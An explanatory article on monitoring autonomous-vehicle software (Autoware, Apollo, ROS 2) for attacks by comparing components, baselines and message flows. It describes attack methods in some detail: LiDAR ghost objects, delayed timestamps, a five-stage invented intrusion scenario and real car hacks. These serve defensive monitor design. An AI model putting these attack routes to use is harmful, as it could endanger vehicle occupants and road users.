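# Detecting attacks on autonomous vehicles by comparing their components

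## How a driving system works and what a monitor can observe

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Its software is a chain of components. Some read the sensors, others work out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, and others choose a path and turn it into commands for the steering and brakes. An attack deliberately interferes with this chain, for instance by using a laser to add false points to a distance sensor's data or a program to alter the messages between two components. A monitor is a separate program that checks the chain for signs of an attack while the vehicle drives. It can do this by comparing the components with each other, because data that look normal at one point in the chain may contradict data at another.

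Commercial operators publish little about their vehicles' internal workings, so much of the public research uses two open-source driving systems, Autoware, from the Autoware Foundation, and Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes Autoware as increasingly the common benchmark for timing studies. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* divides the software into sensing, map, localization, perception, planning, control and a vehicle interface. This remains the default division in Autoware 2.0, although Autoware's *Architecture design* now places AI planning beside the older rule-based planner. An end-to-end driving model, a single neural network that maps sensor data to a path or driving commands, has fewer intermediate outputs for a monitor to compare.

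### From a sensor reading to the brakes

As an example, an autonomous vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a car stopped 40 metres ahead in its lane. A camera records the car as a patch of pixels, which gives plenty of detail about what it is but only indirect evidence of how far away it is. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of 3D points, some of which outline the car's rear. A radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and the closing speed, here 10 metres per second. For the autonomous vehicle itself, satellite positioning gives its place on the map, and an inertial sensor measures its acceleration and rotation.

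The sensing component cleans up these readings. In Autoware's *Sensing component design*, it crops the LiDAR point cloud, corrects distortion from the vehicle's movement during a scan, removes outliers and merges the clouds from several LiDARs. It passes camera images on unchanged.

Two branches, localization and perception, then run in parallel. Localization estimates the vehicle's own position, heading and speed. Autoware does this by matching the LiDAR point cloud against a stored map and combining the result with satellite and inertial data. Perception turns sensor data into a list of the objects, lanes and signs around the vehicle. Detectors find objects in the images and the point cloud, and sensor fusion combines their results into one estimate. A tracker links detections over time and estimates each object's speed, and a prediction step adds the paths the object may take. The object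 message in Autoware's *Perception* interface holds an identifier, the probability that the object exists, and the object's class (such as car, pedestrian or animal), position, speed, acceleration, shape and predicted paths. For the stopped car, the class should be "car" and the speed close to zero.

Perception also passes on the points that do not belong to the ground, without a shape or speed. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, therefore receives the stopped car both as an object and as bare points, and this duplication is useful to a monitor.

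In Autoware's *Planning* interface, the planner outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of points, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration. A trajectory that stops 5 metres short of the car has to reduce the speed from 10 metres per second to zero over 35 metres, which takes steady braking of about 1.4 metres per second squared. A validator checks the trajectory before the controller gets it. The controller compares the trajectory with the vehicle's current position and speed, then issues a control command, which Autoware's *Control* interface defines as having a steering angle, a speed and an acceleration.

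The last step is actuation, which Autoware's *Vehicle interface* page describes. On a vehicle with ordinary pedals, a converter looks up the brake value that produces the requested deceleration at the current speed. The vehicle reports its measured speed and steering angle back to the software, so a monitor can also compare the command with the result.

The table below gives typical rates in hertz (Hz, times per second). The sensor rates come from two data-collecting vehicles, one described in *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* (2026) and the other in *PAVE* (2025). The other rates come from Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*. These Autoware rates describe a tutorial setup and date from 2023, before Autoware 2.0.

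| Component | What it passes on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Cloud of 3D points | 10 Hz |
| Camera | Image | 10 to 30 Hz |
| Radar | Detections with distance and speed | about 18 Hz |
| Satellite positioning | Position | 20 Hz |
| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rotation | 200 Hz |
| Map matching | Position and heading from LiDAR | 10 Hz |
| Localization, final estimate | Position, heading and speed | 50 Hz |
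| Perception | Objects with predicted paths | 10 Hz |
| Planner | Trajectory | 10 Hz |
| Control | Steering, speed and acceleration command | 33 Hz |

These rates differ a good deal between setups, so a rate that is normal on one vehicle would mean a serious failure on another. For example, Autonoma Labs lists satellite positioning at 1 Hz and the inertial sensor at 30 Hz for a simulator that works with Autoware.

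### Messages, topics and timestamps

Autoware runs on ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware (software that carries data between programs). As ROS 2's *Topics* page explains, a program (a "node") publishes messages to a named topic, and every node that subscribes to that topic receives them. Autoware's trajectories, for example, are published to /planning/trajectory. Apollo has its own middleware, Cyber RT, and Apollo's *Cyber RT Terms* uses the word "channel" for much the same thing. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical driving scenario in Autoware.Auto, an older branch of Autoware, involves around 80 connected nodes. Even automated parking involves about 30 nodes and more than 50 main topics.

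A monitor can subscribe to any of these topics without interrupting the flow of data, just as ROS 2's recording tool does. The same openness also helps attackers. According to *LLMSec-AV* (2026), which examines software weaknesses in autonomous vehicles, ROS 2 lets any program with network access publish to a topic unless the operator has set up optional security plugins. The receiving node does not generally check who sent a message. ROS 2 does enforce the type of each field, so a speed has to be a number, but it would still accept an infinite or undefined number, or a false speed of 8 metres per second.

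Messages about sensors and driving usually carry a timestamp, which ROS's *Header* definition stores in seconds and nanoseconds. A monitor has to distinguish the time of capture from the time of arrival. If a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second captures a camera image 80 milliseconds (ms) before a LiDAR scan, it moves 0.8 metres between the two, and a comparison that ignores this will place a stopped car at two different positions. The publisher writes the capture time, so an attacker who controls the publisher can falsify it, whereas the arrival time comes from the receiver's own clock.

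Some nodes start work when a message arrives, but many others, as Autoware's *Task scheduling* page describes, start on a timer and take the newest message available. With tracking and planning on 100 ms timers and control on a 30 ms timer, data about the stopped car can wait up to 230 ms in total, excluding computing time. The vehicle covers 2.3 metres in that time. Timers can also hide a stalled planner, because a controller that does not check the age of its trajectory will keep sending commands from an old plan at the usual rate.

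### The three things a monitor can observe

A monitor can observe the flow of messages, the time and computing power that the components use, and their outputs. Autoware already has simple tools for all three, mostly for catching faults.

Autoware's *topic state monitor* reports when a topic has never delivered a message, has slowed down or has stopped. By default, it gives a warning below 0.5 Hz, an error below 0.1 Hz and a timeout after one second without a message. These settings are so loose that a 10 Hz topic could lose almost nine in ten of its messages, evenly spread, without triggering a report, so an operator has to choose tighter values for each topic. The tool also has no status for a rate that is too high, which is the expected effect of an attacker publishing false messages alongside the real ones. Autoware's January 2026 specification for */control/command/control_cmd* is stricter.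 It requires an error report when commands arrive too slowly or too quickly, when a target value is unacceptable, and when the vehicle fails to reach the target.

Another Autoware tool measures the processor and memory use of each group of nodes that share a process. Autoware also defines response times along chosen paths, for example from a LiDAR scan to the planner's use of the result. Apollo has had comparable checks for years. Version 5.5 already monitored running modules, data frequency, processor load and end-to-end delay. These measurements can show signs of an attack because, as Yano and Azumi stress, execution time depends strongly on the number of objects and the density of the point cloud. Many false objects would probably slow perception down, but so would a busy junction.

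The outputs hold the most information and take the most work to check. Autoware has a control validator, automatic emergency braking, a lane departure checker and a collision detector. All of these check for unsafe driving, whatever its cause, and some rely on data they would have to verify to detect an attack. Emergency braking uses the perceived objects and the obstacle points, so it would not brake for the stopped car if an attack removed the car from both.

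### Baselines, residuals and thresholds

Anomaly detection means looking for departures from a baseline, which is a model of normal behavior that engineers either specify in advance or learn from recorded driving. The residual is the difference between a measured value and the value the model predicted. The monitor raises an alarm when the residual passes a chosen threshold. It can raise a false alarm when there is no attack, or miss an attack that keeps the residual below the threshold.

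ROS 2's *Enabling topic statistics (C++)* tutorial supplies numbers for a small example. A test program sends a message about twice a second, and the measured gap between messages averages 499.3 ms with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.45 ms. Suppose a monitor takes 499.3 ms as its baseline and raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 2 ms in either direction. The four events here are invented:

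| Event | Gap | Residual | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 499.8 ms | +0.5 ms | No | Correct |
| Computer briefly busy with another task | 503.3 ms | +4.0 ms | Yes | False alarm |
| Attacker inserts an extra message | 210.3 ms | −289.0 ms | Yes | Attack detected |
| Attacker changes the content and keeps the timing | 499.1 ms | −0.2 ms | No | Missed attack |

Raising the threshold to 5 ms would remove the false alarm and still catch the extra message, but it would miss an attack that delays each message by 4.5 ms. An attack kept small or plausible enough to stay below the threshold is called a stealthy attack. No timing threshold will catch the altered content in the last row, so the monitor also needs to check the content.

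False alarms add up quickly at a real vehicle's message rates. A topic at 10 Hz carries 36,000 messages an hour, so a check that wrongly flags one message in 10,000 produces about 3.6 false alarms an hour on that topic alone.

### Known attacks, faults and bad weather

Another approach is to look for the signatures of known attacks, as a virus scanner does. Signature matching tends to be precise and identifies the attack behind an alarm, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Classifiers trained on labeled examples of attacks share some of this weakness. *Securing Swarms* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers simulated flooding a ROS 2 topic with messages and tested four detectors. A neural network trained on labeled attacks reached 97% accuracy, while the only detector trained without labels reached 64%. That gap is a real disadvantage of anomaly detection,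 but the experiment favored detectors trained on labels, because flooding is a crude attack that is easy to simulate and label, while a new attack has no labeled examples.

Detecting an anomaly does not reveal its cause. An attacker can cut off a camera's feed, but so can a loose connector. Heavy rain can scatter laser pulses and leave stray points in the LiDAR cloud, and dense traffic raises the computing load. The cause may not matter much for the immediate response. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for monitoring automated vehicles, has one monitor for the system's functions and another for unusual scenes, and an alarm from either can trigger the same reduced driving mode. But the cause matters a great deal when evaluating a monitor. Unlike a fault or rain, an attacker can choose when to act and keep each change small, so a monitor that catches every broken sensor in a test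 may still miss a careful attack.

### Why one component is not enough

Many published detectors guard a single component, often a sensor. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks on a sensor, such as a laser aimed at a LiDAR, from attacks that alter the scene, such as a misleading pattern on the road. When the attack is in the scene, the camera records the pattern accurately, so a detector that looks for camera tampering finds none.

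Replay is an even clearer case. Curran and colleagues cite work on Apollo 7.0, now an old release, in which attackers caused dangerous accidents by recording scene data and playing it back. Every replayed frame is genuine sensor data, with realistic noise and objects. A monitor can still detect the attack by comparing the vehicle's motion in the recording with its current motion, as measured by the inertial sensor.

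The stopped car shows how such an error can travel down the chain. Suppose an attacker shifts the car's position in the object list three metres to the left, into the next lane. The message is well formed and arrives on time, and a stationary car in the next lane is not unusual. A planner that relies on the object list plans to continue at 10 metres per second, which would be reasonable if the lane were empty, and the controller follows the plan accurately. Separate checks on perception, planning and control would all pass, and the vehicle would still hit the car. A consistency check, which tests whether two outputs that should agree do agree, could catch the attack, because the radar still measures something 40 metres straight ahead and the obstacle points still lie in the lane. This check would miss a coordinated attack, in which the attacker also alters the radar data and the obstacle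 points to match the false position.

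## Tracing an attack from its entry point to the vehicle's motion

Perceiving the car in the next lane instead of its own caused a crash because every component after perception used the wrong position. Many errors do not cause a crash. A tracker can carry an object through a frame in which the detector misses it, and a slow vehicle does not need to brake hard for a false object 100 metres away. A monitor has limited computing time, and people will stop trusting it if it raises too many false alarms. Its designer therefore needs to know which errors can reach the steering and brakes, and by what route.

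Most early research studied attacks only on the first component, perception. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in driving systems (an SoK, or "systematization of knowledge", is a survey in computer security). More than 86% of the work targeted perception, and none of it covered prediction or planning. They also tested attacks on stop sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted the results for the whole vehicle, so an attack's success rate against a detector does not reliably predict the danger on the road.

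### The System Error Propagation Graph

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a later survey with the same short title, trace each attack with a diagram called a System Error Propagation Graph. It has three types of node:

- An attack node is the point where the attacker first interferes, such as laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR.
- An error node is something wrong inside the driving system, such as a false object in the detector's output.
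- An impact node is a consequence on the road, such as hard braking or a collision.

Each link between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to pass. A link can start from several nodes. For example, if a vehicle fuses camera and LiDAR detections, hiding an object from the fused list may require errors in both.

The conditions refer to attributes of the nodes. Four of them have three levels each:

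| Attribute | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker does not control the error | The attacker aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error precisely and reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | The error affects several frames, but not consistently | The error appears in every frame |
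| Intensity | Nobody could tell the error from an ordinary fault | The error is noticeable but has limited effect | The error clearly exceeds ordinary faults |
| Distance from the attacked vehicle | Close enough to need an immediate response | Near enough to matter soon | Too far away to affect the vehicle directly |

Two yes-or-no attributes record whether the attacked vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time. The error changes, for example, when a false object appears to move.

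An error node normally inherits its attributes from the node before it, and a set of rules then adjusts them. If an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity can be no higher than medium. Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high, because a tracker fills in missing detections. Prediction can turn a medium distance into a close one, because it extends an object's path into the future. An error needs at least medium continuity to enter tracking and high continuity to enter prediction, and in both cases it must also change over time. An error causes braking or a collision only if it is close to the attacked vehicle and that vehicle is moving.

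### A ghost vehicle by two routes

Zhang and colleagues work through an attack in which a laser adds a nonexistent vehicle to the LiDAR data. In the direct route, the detector reports a vehicle just ahead and the planner brakes hard. This route works in theory but often fails in practice, because the condition on distance requires a close object, and a convincing object within about 5 metres of a modern LiDAR is difficult to create. A real object at that range returns a dense cluster of points, while the laser can add only a limited number of points within a narrow angle. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder to match false returns to them.

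The longer route starts with a false object that is farther away and appears to move. The tracker assigns it a speed and heading, and the prediction step extends its path until it crosses the vehicle's path. The planner then makes the vehicle brake for a place the false object has not reached.

This gets around the limit on distance, as an example with invented numbers shows. The autonomous vehicle is again travelling at 10 metres per second. The tracker reports a false vehicle 20 metres ahead in the next lane, 3 metres to the left, moving forward at 5 metres per second and drifting right at 1 metre per second. The prediction for three seconds later puts the false vehicle 15 metres further forward and 3 metres to the right, in the autonomous vehicle's lane. The autonomous vehicle would have covered 30 metres by then, so the false vehicle would be only 5 metres ahead. The planner therefore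 brakes now, although the attacker has created nothing closer than 20 metres.

So a monitor that examines only nearby objects would miss this attack. The longer route also gives the monitor more evidence to check, because the attacker has to keep the false object's movement plausible from frame to frame. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, an attack on prediction was much harder to sustain over six frames than to achieve in one. The graph applies only if the vehicle gives the LiDAR more weight than the camera when it fuses their detections. Otherwise, the false object disappears before it reaches the tracker.

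The same attack can succeed in one driving system and fail in another. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may skip prediction if the object is moving too slowly. One published attack used small detection errors to make a parked car seem about to move, but Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not predict movement for such a car. A designer therefore has to draw the graph for the software the vehicle runs.

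### What the survey found

Zhang and colleagues selected 121 papers, mainly from 2015 to 2025, on attacks and defenses for cars, ground robots and drones. Working separately, two experts drew a graph for each attack, then compared their versions and settled the differences. Fifteen other researchers then each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. This limits the graphs' use in planning a monitor, because they can show that a route exists but not how likely an attack is to get through.

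Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with sensor fusion. Many of the other 55 might fail on a vehicle that combines data from its sensors, since a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data. They might also succeed after some adaptation. Catching all 59 in their published form is therefore little evidence that a detector would work on a vehicle with sensor fusion.

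The survey also describes 12 attack paths that researchers had barely explored. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, using existing programs for detection, tracking and prediction:

- They switched a nearby object's class from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track, and the car's predicted path vanished with its history. A monitor could look for an object that changes class while its position and size stay the same.
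- They delayed the LiDAR data by one second. The detector put some objects in the wrong place and missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead.
- They shifted the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. In one case, the prediction step then wrongly showed another vehicle accelerating towards it. An error like this moves all the surrounding objects together, which real traffic does not do.

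These trials used representative scenes, and no vehicle acted on the results. They are good evidence that errors can pass from one component to the next, but provide little evidence of how often this would happen.

The graphs are fairly quick to draw. Of the researchers who checked them, 73% thought an expert could draw one for a familiar paper in under an hour. Language models also drafted graphs from the papers' full text, and roughly two-thirds of the drafts had no structural errors. The rest had invented nodes or unsupported links, so an engineer still has to check every draft.

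### Deciding what the monitor must catch

Once the graphs are drawn, the designer can cross out the routes that the vehicle's own software reliably blocks and look for links that many of the remaining routes share. A check on a shared link covers several attacks at once, including ones nobody has tried. Almost every route to a collision or to needless braking passes through the planner, so checking the plan against the scene covers many attacks. However, this check comes late, when there may be little time left to respond. Zhang and colleagues add that checks on control software work best against large or persistent deviations and less well against subtle ones. Checks on perception can act earlier, and they exploit the fact that many sensor attacks are imprecise or intermittent.

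The designer should be more careful about ruling out a route because the attacker's equipment is too limited. Better lasers may let attackers fake a close object, and an attacker with access to the vehicle's computers needs no laser. Zhang and colleagues leave network attacks on connected vehicles out of their survey, which is its most important gap for a monitor that compares components. A program that can write to the object list could place a ghost vehicle exactly 3 metres ahead in every frame. Precision and continuity would both be high, which would open the direct route to hard braking. The later part of the graph remains useful, but the designer has to add attack nodes for compromised components.

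The survey also excludes end-to-end driving models, whose graphs would have fewer error nodes because the models have fewer intermediate outputs. Another gap is stealth, which Zhang and colleagues discuss only occasionally.

### Stealthy, coordinated and multi-stage attacks

These three terms describe different properties, and one attack can have all of them.

A stealthy attack stays below the monitor's alarm threshold. Some attacks on satellite positioning, for example, start with a small position error and increase it gradually, so the filter combining the position data accepts each step. A check on single readings will miss this. A check that adds up small residuals over time is more likely to catch it, because ordinary errors tend to cancel out, while the attacker's errors are all in the same direction.

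A coordinated attack alters several sensors or components so that they still agree. Two of the survey's underexplored paths are coordinated attacks, one on the camera and LiDAR and the other on satellite positioning and the inertial sensor. Even an obvious false object, such as a truck filling half the camera image, would pass a comparison with the LiDAR if the same truck appeared there. To detect the attack, the monitor has to compare the altered data with a source the attacker could not reach, perhaps the radar.

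In a multi-stage attack, the attacker takes successive steps in different components, each enabling the next. For example, an attacker might break into the entertainment system, use it to reach the internal network and then send steering commands. The ghost vehicle is not a multi-stage attack, because the attacker acts only on the LiDAR, even though the effects spread through four components. Checks on individual components may rate each step as a minor anomaly, or may not cover that part of the vehicle. To recognize the attack, a monitor has to store earlier anomalies and connect them, which is difficult if hours pass between the break-in and the steering commands.

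### Intrusions into real vehicles

The best-known example dates from 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet through its entertainment system's cellular connection. That system could not send commands directly to the rest of the car, so they rewrote the software on a neighboring chip that could. They then cut the engine's power to the wheels while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving on a highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

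Ten years later, researchers at the security company PCAutomotive took a similar route into a 2020 Nissan Leaf. *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) lists the steps in order: Bluetooth, persistent access, the car's internal message network (the CAN bus), the gateway that filters messages, and diagnostic commands specific to the Leaf. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that the researchers also set up a control channel over the cellular network.

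This attack also crossed from the entertainment system to the driving functions through a separate chip. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let an attacker on the entertainment unit's main processor run code on this chip and send arbitrary CAN messages. Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports that the researchers could turn the steering wheel while the car was moving but could not control the throttle or brakes, although press accounts disagree about the brakes.

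An attack can also start far from the car. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* describes a 2025 security audit of an unnamed carmaker. The auditors found a flaw in a contractor's public wiki, extracted password data and guessed some of the passwords. These gave them access to the contractor's issue tracker, which held configuration details for the system that connects the carmaker's vehicles to its servers. Kaspersky reports that an attacker could have gained control of this system, and then forced gear changes or switched off the engine of a moving car. A monitor inside the vehicle could not have observed the early steps, which took place on other companies' computers. The first sign it could have detected was an unexpected command arriving over the cellular link.

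All of these were demonstrations or audits by researchers. Criminals have also reached vehicle computers. *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (ThaiCERT, August 2026) summarizes a Kaspersky report on multi-stage malware that infected dashboard computers through their update mechanism. The malware's purpose, however, is advertising fraud and relaying other people's internet traffic. Attackers have many possible entry points. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) counted 76 previously unknown flaws that researchers demonstrated in automotive systems over three days in January.

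None of these cases involved a driverless vehicle. A brief news search in December 2026 found no public report of a multi-stage attack on an operating driverless service. Operators may not have disclosed incidents, so this is weak evidence that none has happened. Without a recorded attack of this kind to learn from, a monitor's designer has to combine the known intrusions into ordinary cars with laboratory attacks on driving software.

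### One attack in five stages

The following invented scenario combines the two. The vehicle is again travelling at 10 metres per second towards a car stopped 40 metres ahead. The attack on the LiDAR's timing comes from *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025).

The attacker first takes over a networked component. In this example, it is a computer that receives LiDAR scans, passes them to the driving software and accepts remote updates. Shahriar and colleagues list insecure updates, unpatched software and the diagnostic port as ways into such a computer.

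The attacker then delays each scan by half a second and gives it a current timestamp, but leaves its points unchanged. Sensor fusion normally pairs the camera image and LiDAR scan with the closest timestamps, so it combines a current image with an old scan. With a correct timestamp, the software could have rejected the old scan or corrected for the vehicle's movement since it was taken.

Half a second ago, the stopped car was 45 metres away. If fusion relies mainly on the LiDAR for distance, perception now places the car 5 metres too far away. The planner still allows a 5-metre gap, so its trajectory ends at the car's actual rear bumper. The controller therefore requests braking of 1.25 metres per second squared, when the real distance requires 1.43.

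The attacker acts only in the first two stages, and the other three result from the driving system working as designed. The table lists traces that each stage might leave, inferred from how the components work rather than from measurements.

| Stage | Trace it might leave | Check that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised component | An unfamiliar program, an unexpected update or connection, or a change in processor load | Any check on driving data, since these have not changed yet |
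| Altered LiDAR timestamps | A half-second gap or repeated scans when the delay begins; later, scans that show each change in the vehicle's motion half a second after the inertial sensor | A check on message rate or on the difference between timestamp and arrival time, once the delay is steady |
| Misplaced objects | The stopped car at 45 metres in the object list and 40 metres on the radar; map matching that places the vehicle behind its satellite position, if it uses the same scans | A comparison of the object list with the obstacle points, since both come from the delayed scans |
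| Wrong plan | A trajectory that ends where the radar measures an obstacle | A check that the trajectory is smooth and keeps clear of the listed objects |
| Wrong brake command | Braking too weak for the distance on the radar | A comparison of the command with the plan, or of the vehicle's response with the command |

In the earlier example, the obstacle points exposed the false object list because the attacker had changed only the list. Here the obstacle points are misplaced, and they share an upstream source with the object list, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that they are correct. A designer can find such cases by tracing each pair of outputs back through the graph to the sensors.

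This mild version of the attack would probably not cause a crash. The 5-metre error is the distance the vehicle covers in half a second, so it shrinks to 2.5 metres at half the speed and disappears when the vehicle stops. A planner that makes a new trajectory ten times a second would detect that the car is getting closer than expected and brake harder towards the end. A collision would require another problem, such as a slippery road, a longer delay, or a fusion step that loses the stopped car because the image and the scan no longer match. In simulation, Shahriar and colleagues caused collisions and needless braking with timing attacks on Autoware. The monitor should treat the mild version as seriously as the severe one, since an attacker who can delay the scans by half a second can probably delay them for longer.

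## Learning the normal flow of messages

A baseline for message flow describes which programs publish and read each topic, how often messages arrive, how old they are and what values they carry. Message flow is a sensible place to start because it is easy to measure and many attacks are cruder than the five-stage attack. A check on the message rate would have missed the delayed LiDAR scans in that attack, which still arrived ten times a second, with plausible timestamps and unaltered points.

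### What to record

A full driving system has too many connections for an engineer to set every limit by hand. In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) analyzed a February 2026 copy of Autoware's source code and found 786 ROS interfaces in 185 packages: 500 publishers, 248 subscriptions and 38 services, which answer single requests. A practical method is to generate the list of publishers and readers from the source code and the startup files, which can rename topics, and then set the limits from recordings of normal driving.

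The entry for a LiDAR topic might look like this, with invented limits:

| Property | Normal while driving | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The LiDAR driver only | A second program publishes scans |
| Readers | Three known programs | An unknown program subscribes |
| Rate | 9.8 to 10.2 messages per second | 20 messages per second |
| Jitter (variation in the gap between messages) | Up to 3 ms | Gaps alternate between 40 and 160 ms |
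| Order | Each timestamp is later than the last | A timestamp jumps back by 200 ms |
| Age on arrival | 20 to 45 ms | 300 ms |
| Value range | 80,000 to 120,000 points, all with finite coordinates | An empty point cloud |

The monitor needs a separate baseline for each driving mode, such as starting up, parked, driving autonomously or under remote control. A planner may publish nothing while the vehicle is parked, but a one-second gap in its messages on a motorway is an emergency. The monitor usually receives the driving mode as a message. An attacker who can falsify that message could make the monitor use the most permissive baseline, so the monitor should compare the reported mode with the vehicle's speed and gear.

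A range check can miss an invalid number, as *LLMSec-AV* illustrates with a steering controller. A numeric field can hold "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A program that checks only whether the steering value is above the maximum or below the minimum therefore passes "not a number" on as if it were within range. The monitor also has to check that each value is a valid number.

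Autoware's own code rarely checks for timeouts or old data. Of the 2,274 validation checks that Haque and colleagues found, 1,789 tested a range or threshold, 22 tested for a timeout or old data, and 6 tested for invalid numbers. An automatic classifier produced these counts, so they are approximate, but the imbalance is large. Without a test for old data, a program may keep using a value after its publisher has stopped, as with the stalled planner.

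Recording messages can also distort the baseline. ROS 2's standard tools have to subscribe to a topic to observe it, which disturbs the system they are measuring. *ros2probe* (2026) calls this a "probe effect" and presents a tool that observes the traffic from within the operating system instead. A team using the standard tools should record the baseline with the monitor already running, so that the recording includes the monitor's load.

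### Who may publish what

When ROS 2's optional security is turned off, a program on the network can publish false messages, call services, and change other programs' settings. Shahriar and colleagues describe this configuration as common in industry-grade driving software, including Autoware. On such a vehicle, a list of expected publishers is one of the simplest and most useful parts of the baseline.

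SROS 2, the optional security extension, adds certificates, access control and encryption. It can keep an unknown program off the network and stop anyone from altering a message in transit. However, as *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out, it does not establish that the data match the physical world. A LiDAR computer under an attacker's control can send false data because it still has a valid certificate.

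Legitimate programs can also have more access than they need. In their 2020 paper *AVGuardian*, Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues examined this problem in Apollo 5.0, which is now long out of date. Permission to publish or read a topic covered every field in its messages. Programs never used 520 of the 749 fields they received. Of the 203 fields they published, 61 were copied directly from other messages, and the publishing program had no reason to change them.

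Altering one of those copied fields could cause a crash. A program in the satellite-positioning driver copied the vehicle's position into a message that perception used to place obstacles. In simulation, the researchers altered the copy so that perception placed a car ahead in another lane, and the vehicle drove into that car. To prevent this, AVGuardian has the original publisher sign the value digitally, and the middleware verifies the signature before delivering the copy. AVGuardian also blanks fields that the receiving program does not need. These measures raised the average delay between a localization message and the resulting control command from 110 to 118 ms.

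AVGuardian also gave each topic its own expiry time to catch replayed messages. In the hardest test, the attacker replayed the most recent earlier value. Expiry times of about 10 ms for point clouds and 111 ms for control commands caught 99% of the replays, but false-alarm rates reached 5.5% for localization, which would mean almost three false alarms a second on a topic running at 50 Hz. Realistic attacks were easier to catch. Moving an obstacle out of the lane with genuine old position data required messages at least four seconds old, while normal messages took less than 110 ms.

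Hong and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls only one program. Their signatures do not help if that program is the original source of the data. Several of the same researchers later worked on *AVMaestro* (Zhang, Singapuram and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a central framework for enforcing such policies because existing defenses had narrow aims and depended on specific platforms.

### Fixed rules, statistical limits and learned models

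Fixed rules work well for anything the system's design determines, such as the permitted publishers, the order of timestamps and the largest possible steering angle. They need no training data, and their alarms, such as "unknown program published a brake command", are easy to understand. But an engineer has to think of each rule and keep it up to date.

Statistical limits suit message rates, jitter and age, which depend on the hardware and are hard to predict from the design. These limits are especially useful on the CAN bus, because a CAN message does not identify its sender. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a detector that recognizes each control unit by the intervals between its regular messages. This can reveal that a different unit has taken over sending the messages, but not that the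 usual unit is sending false values on time.

Learned models can find relationships between signals that nobody has written down. Dang and colleagues selected 20 signals relevant to braking from CAN data recorded on a Kia Soul. One engine-torque signal had a correlation of 0.89 with the throttle position, so a false torque value can be inconsistent with the throttle position even when the torque value is within its normal range. They divided the recording into ten-second windows and, in half of them, put random values into 11 signals for one second. A neural network trained on labeled examples classified 99.47% of the windows correctly and took about 1.6 ms on average.

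That accuracy probably overstates how well the model would do on the road. The data cover 32 minutes in one car, and neighboring windows share nine of their ten seconds. Unless the researchers kept neighboring windows together when splitting the data, the training and test sets contain almost the same driving. Random values also make a signal jump about, which a careful attacker would avoid. When the researchers used full knowledge of the model to calculate small changes to the false data, they fooled it about 99% of the time. Retraining on such examples restored the accuracy, at least against the four methods they tried.

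Results on ROS 2 data are weaker. *Securing Swarms* tested a model on ROSPaCe, a dataset of 30.2 million samples recorded over four days from a ROS 2 system, its network and its operating system. The attacks include network scans, flooding and crashing a node. The model learned from labeled attacks on a different, network-only system and needed no labels for ROSPaCe. It reached 87.9% accuracy and found 95% of the attacks. But its published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged roughly a third of the normal samples, so it would be unusable as an alarm on its own.

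Accuracy can be very misleading on this kind of data. The highest accuracy in the same comparison, 94.7%, came from a simpler model that appears to have flagged everything. It found every attack, and its accuracy equaled its precision, which happens when a detector never classifies a sample as normal. About 94.7% of its test samples must have been attacks. In ordinary driving, almost no samples would be attacks, yet the model would raise an alarm constantly.

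A monitor can combine the methods by starting with the checks that take little computation. *CARdea*, by Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues, does this for messages between vehicles. A statistical check first compares the reported position, speed and acceleration, taking 0.10 ms on a small computer. It decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a learned model, which can run outside the vehicle. CARdea cuts off a sender only if the anomalies persist. In 108 hours of simulated traffic, it detected 95% of the false data on average, with a false-alarm rate of 0.55%.

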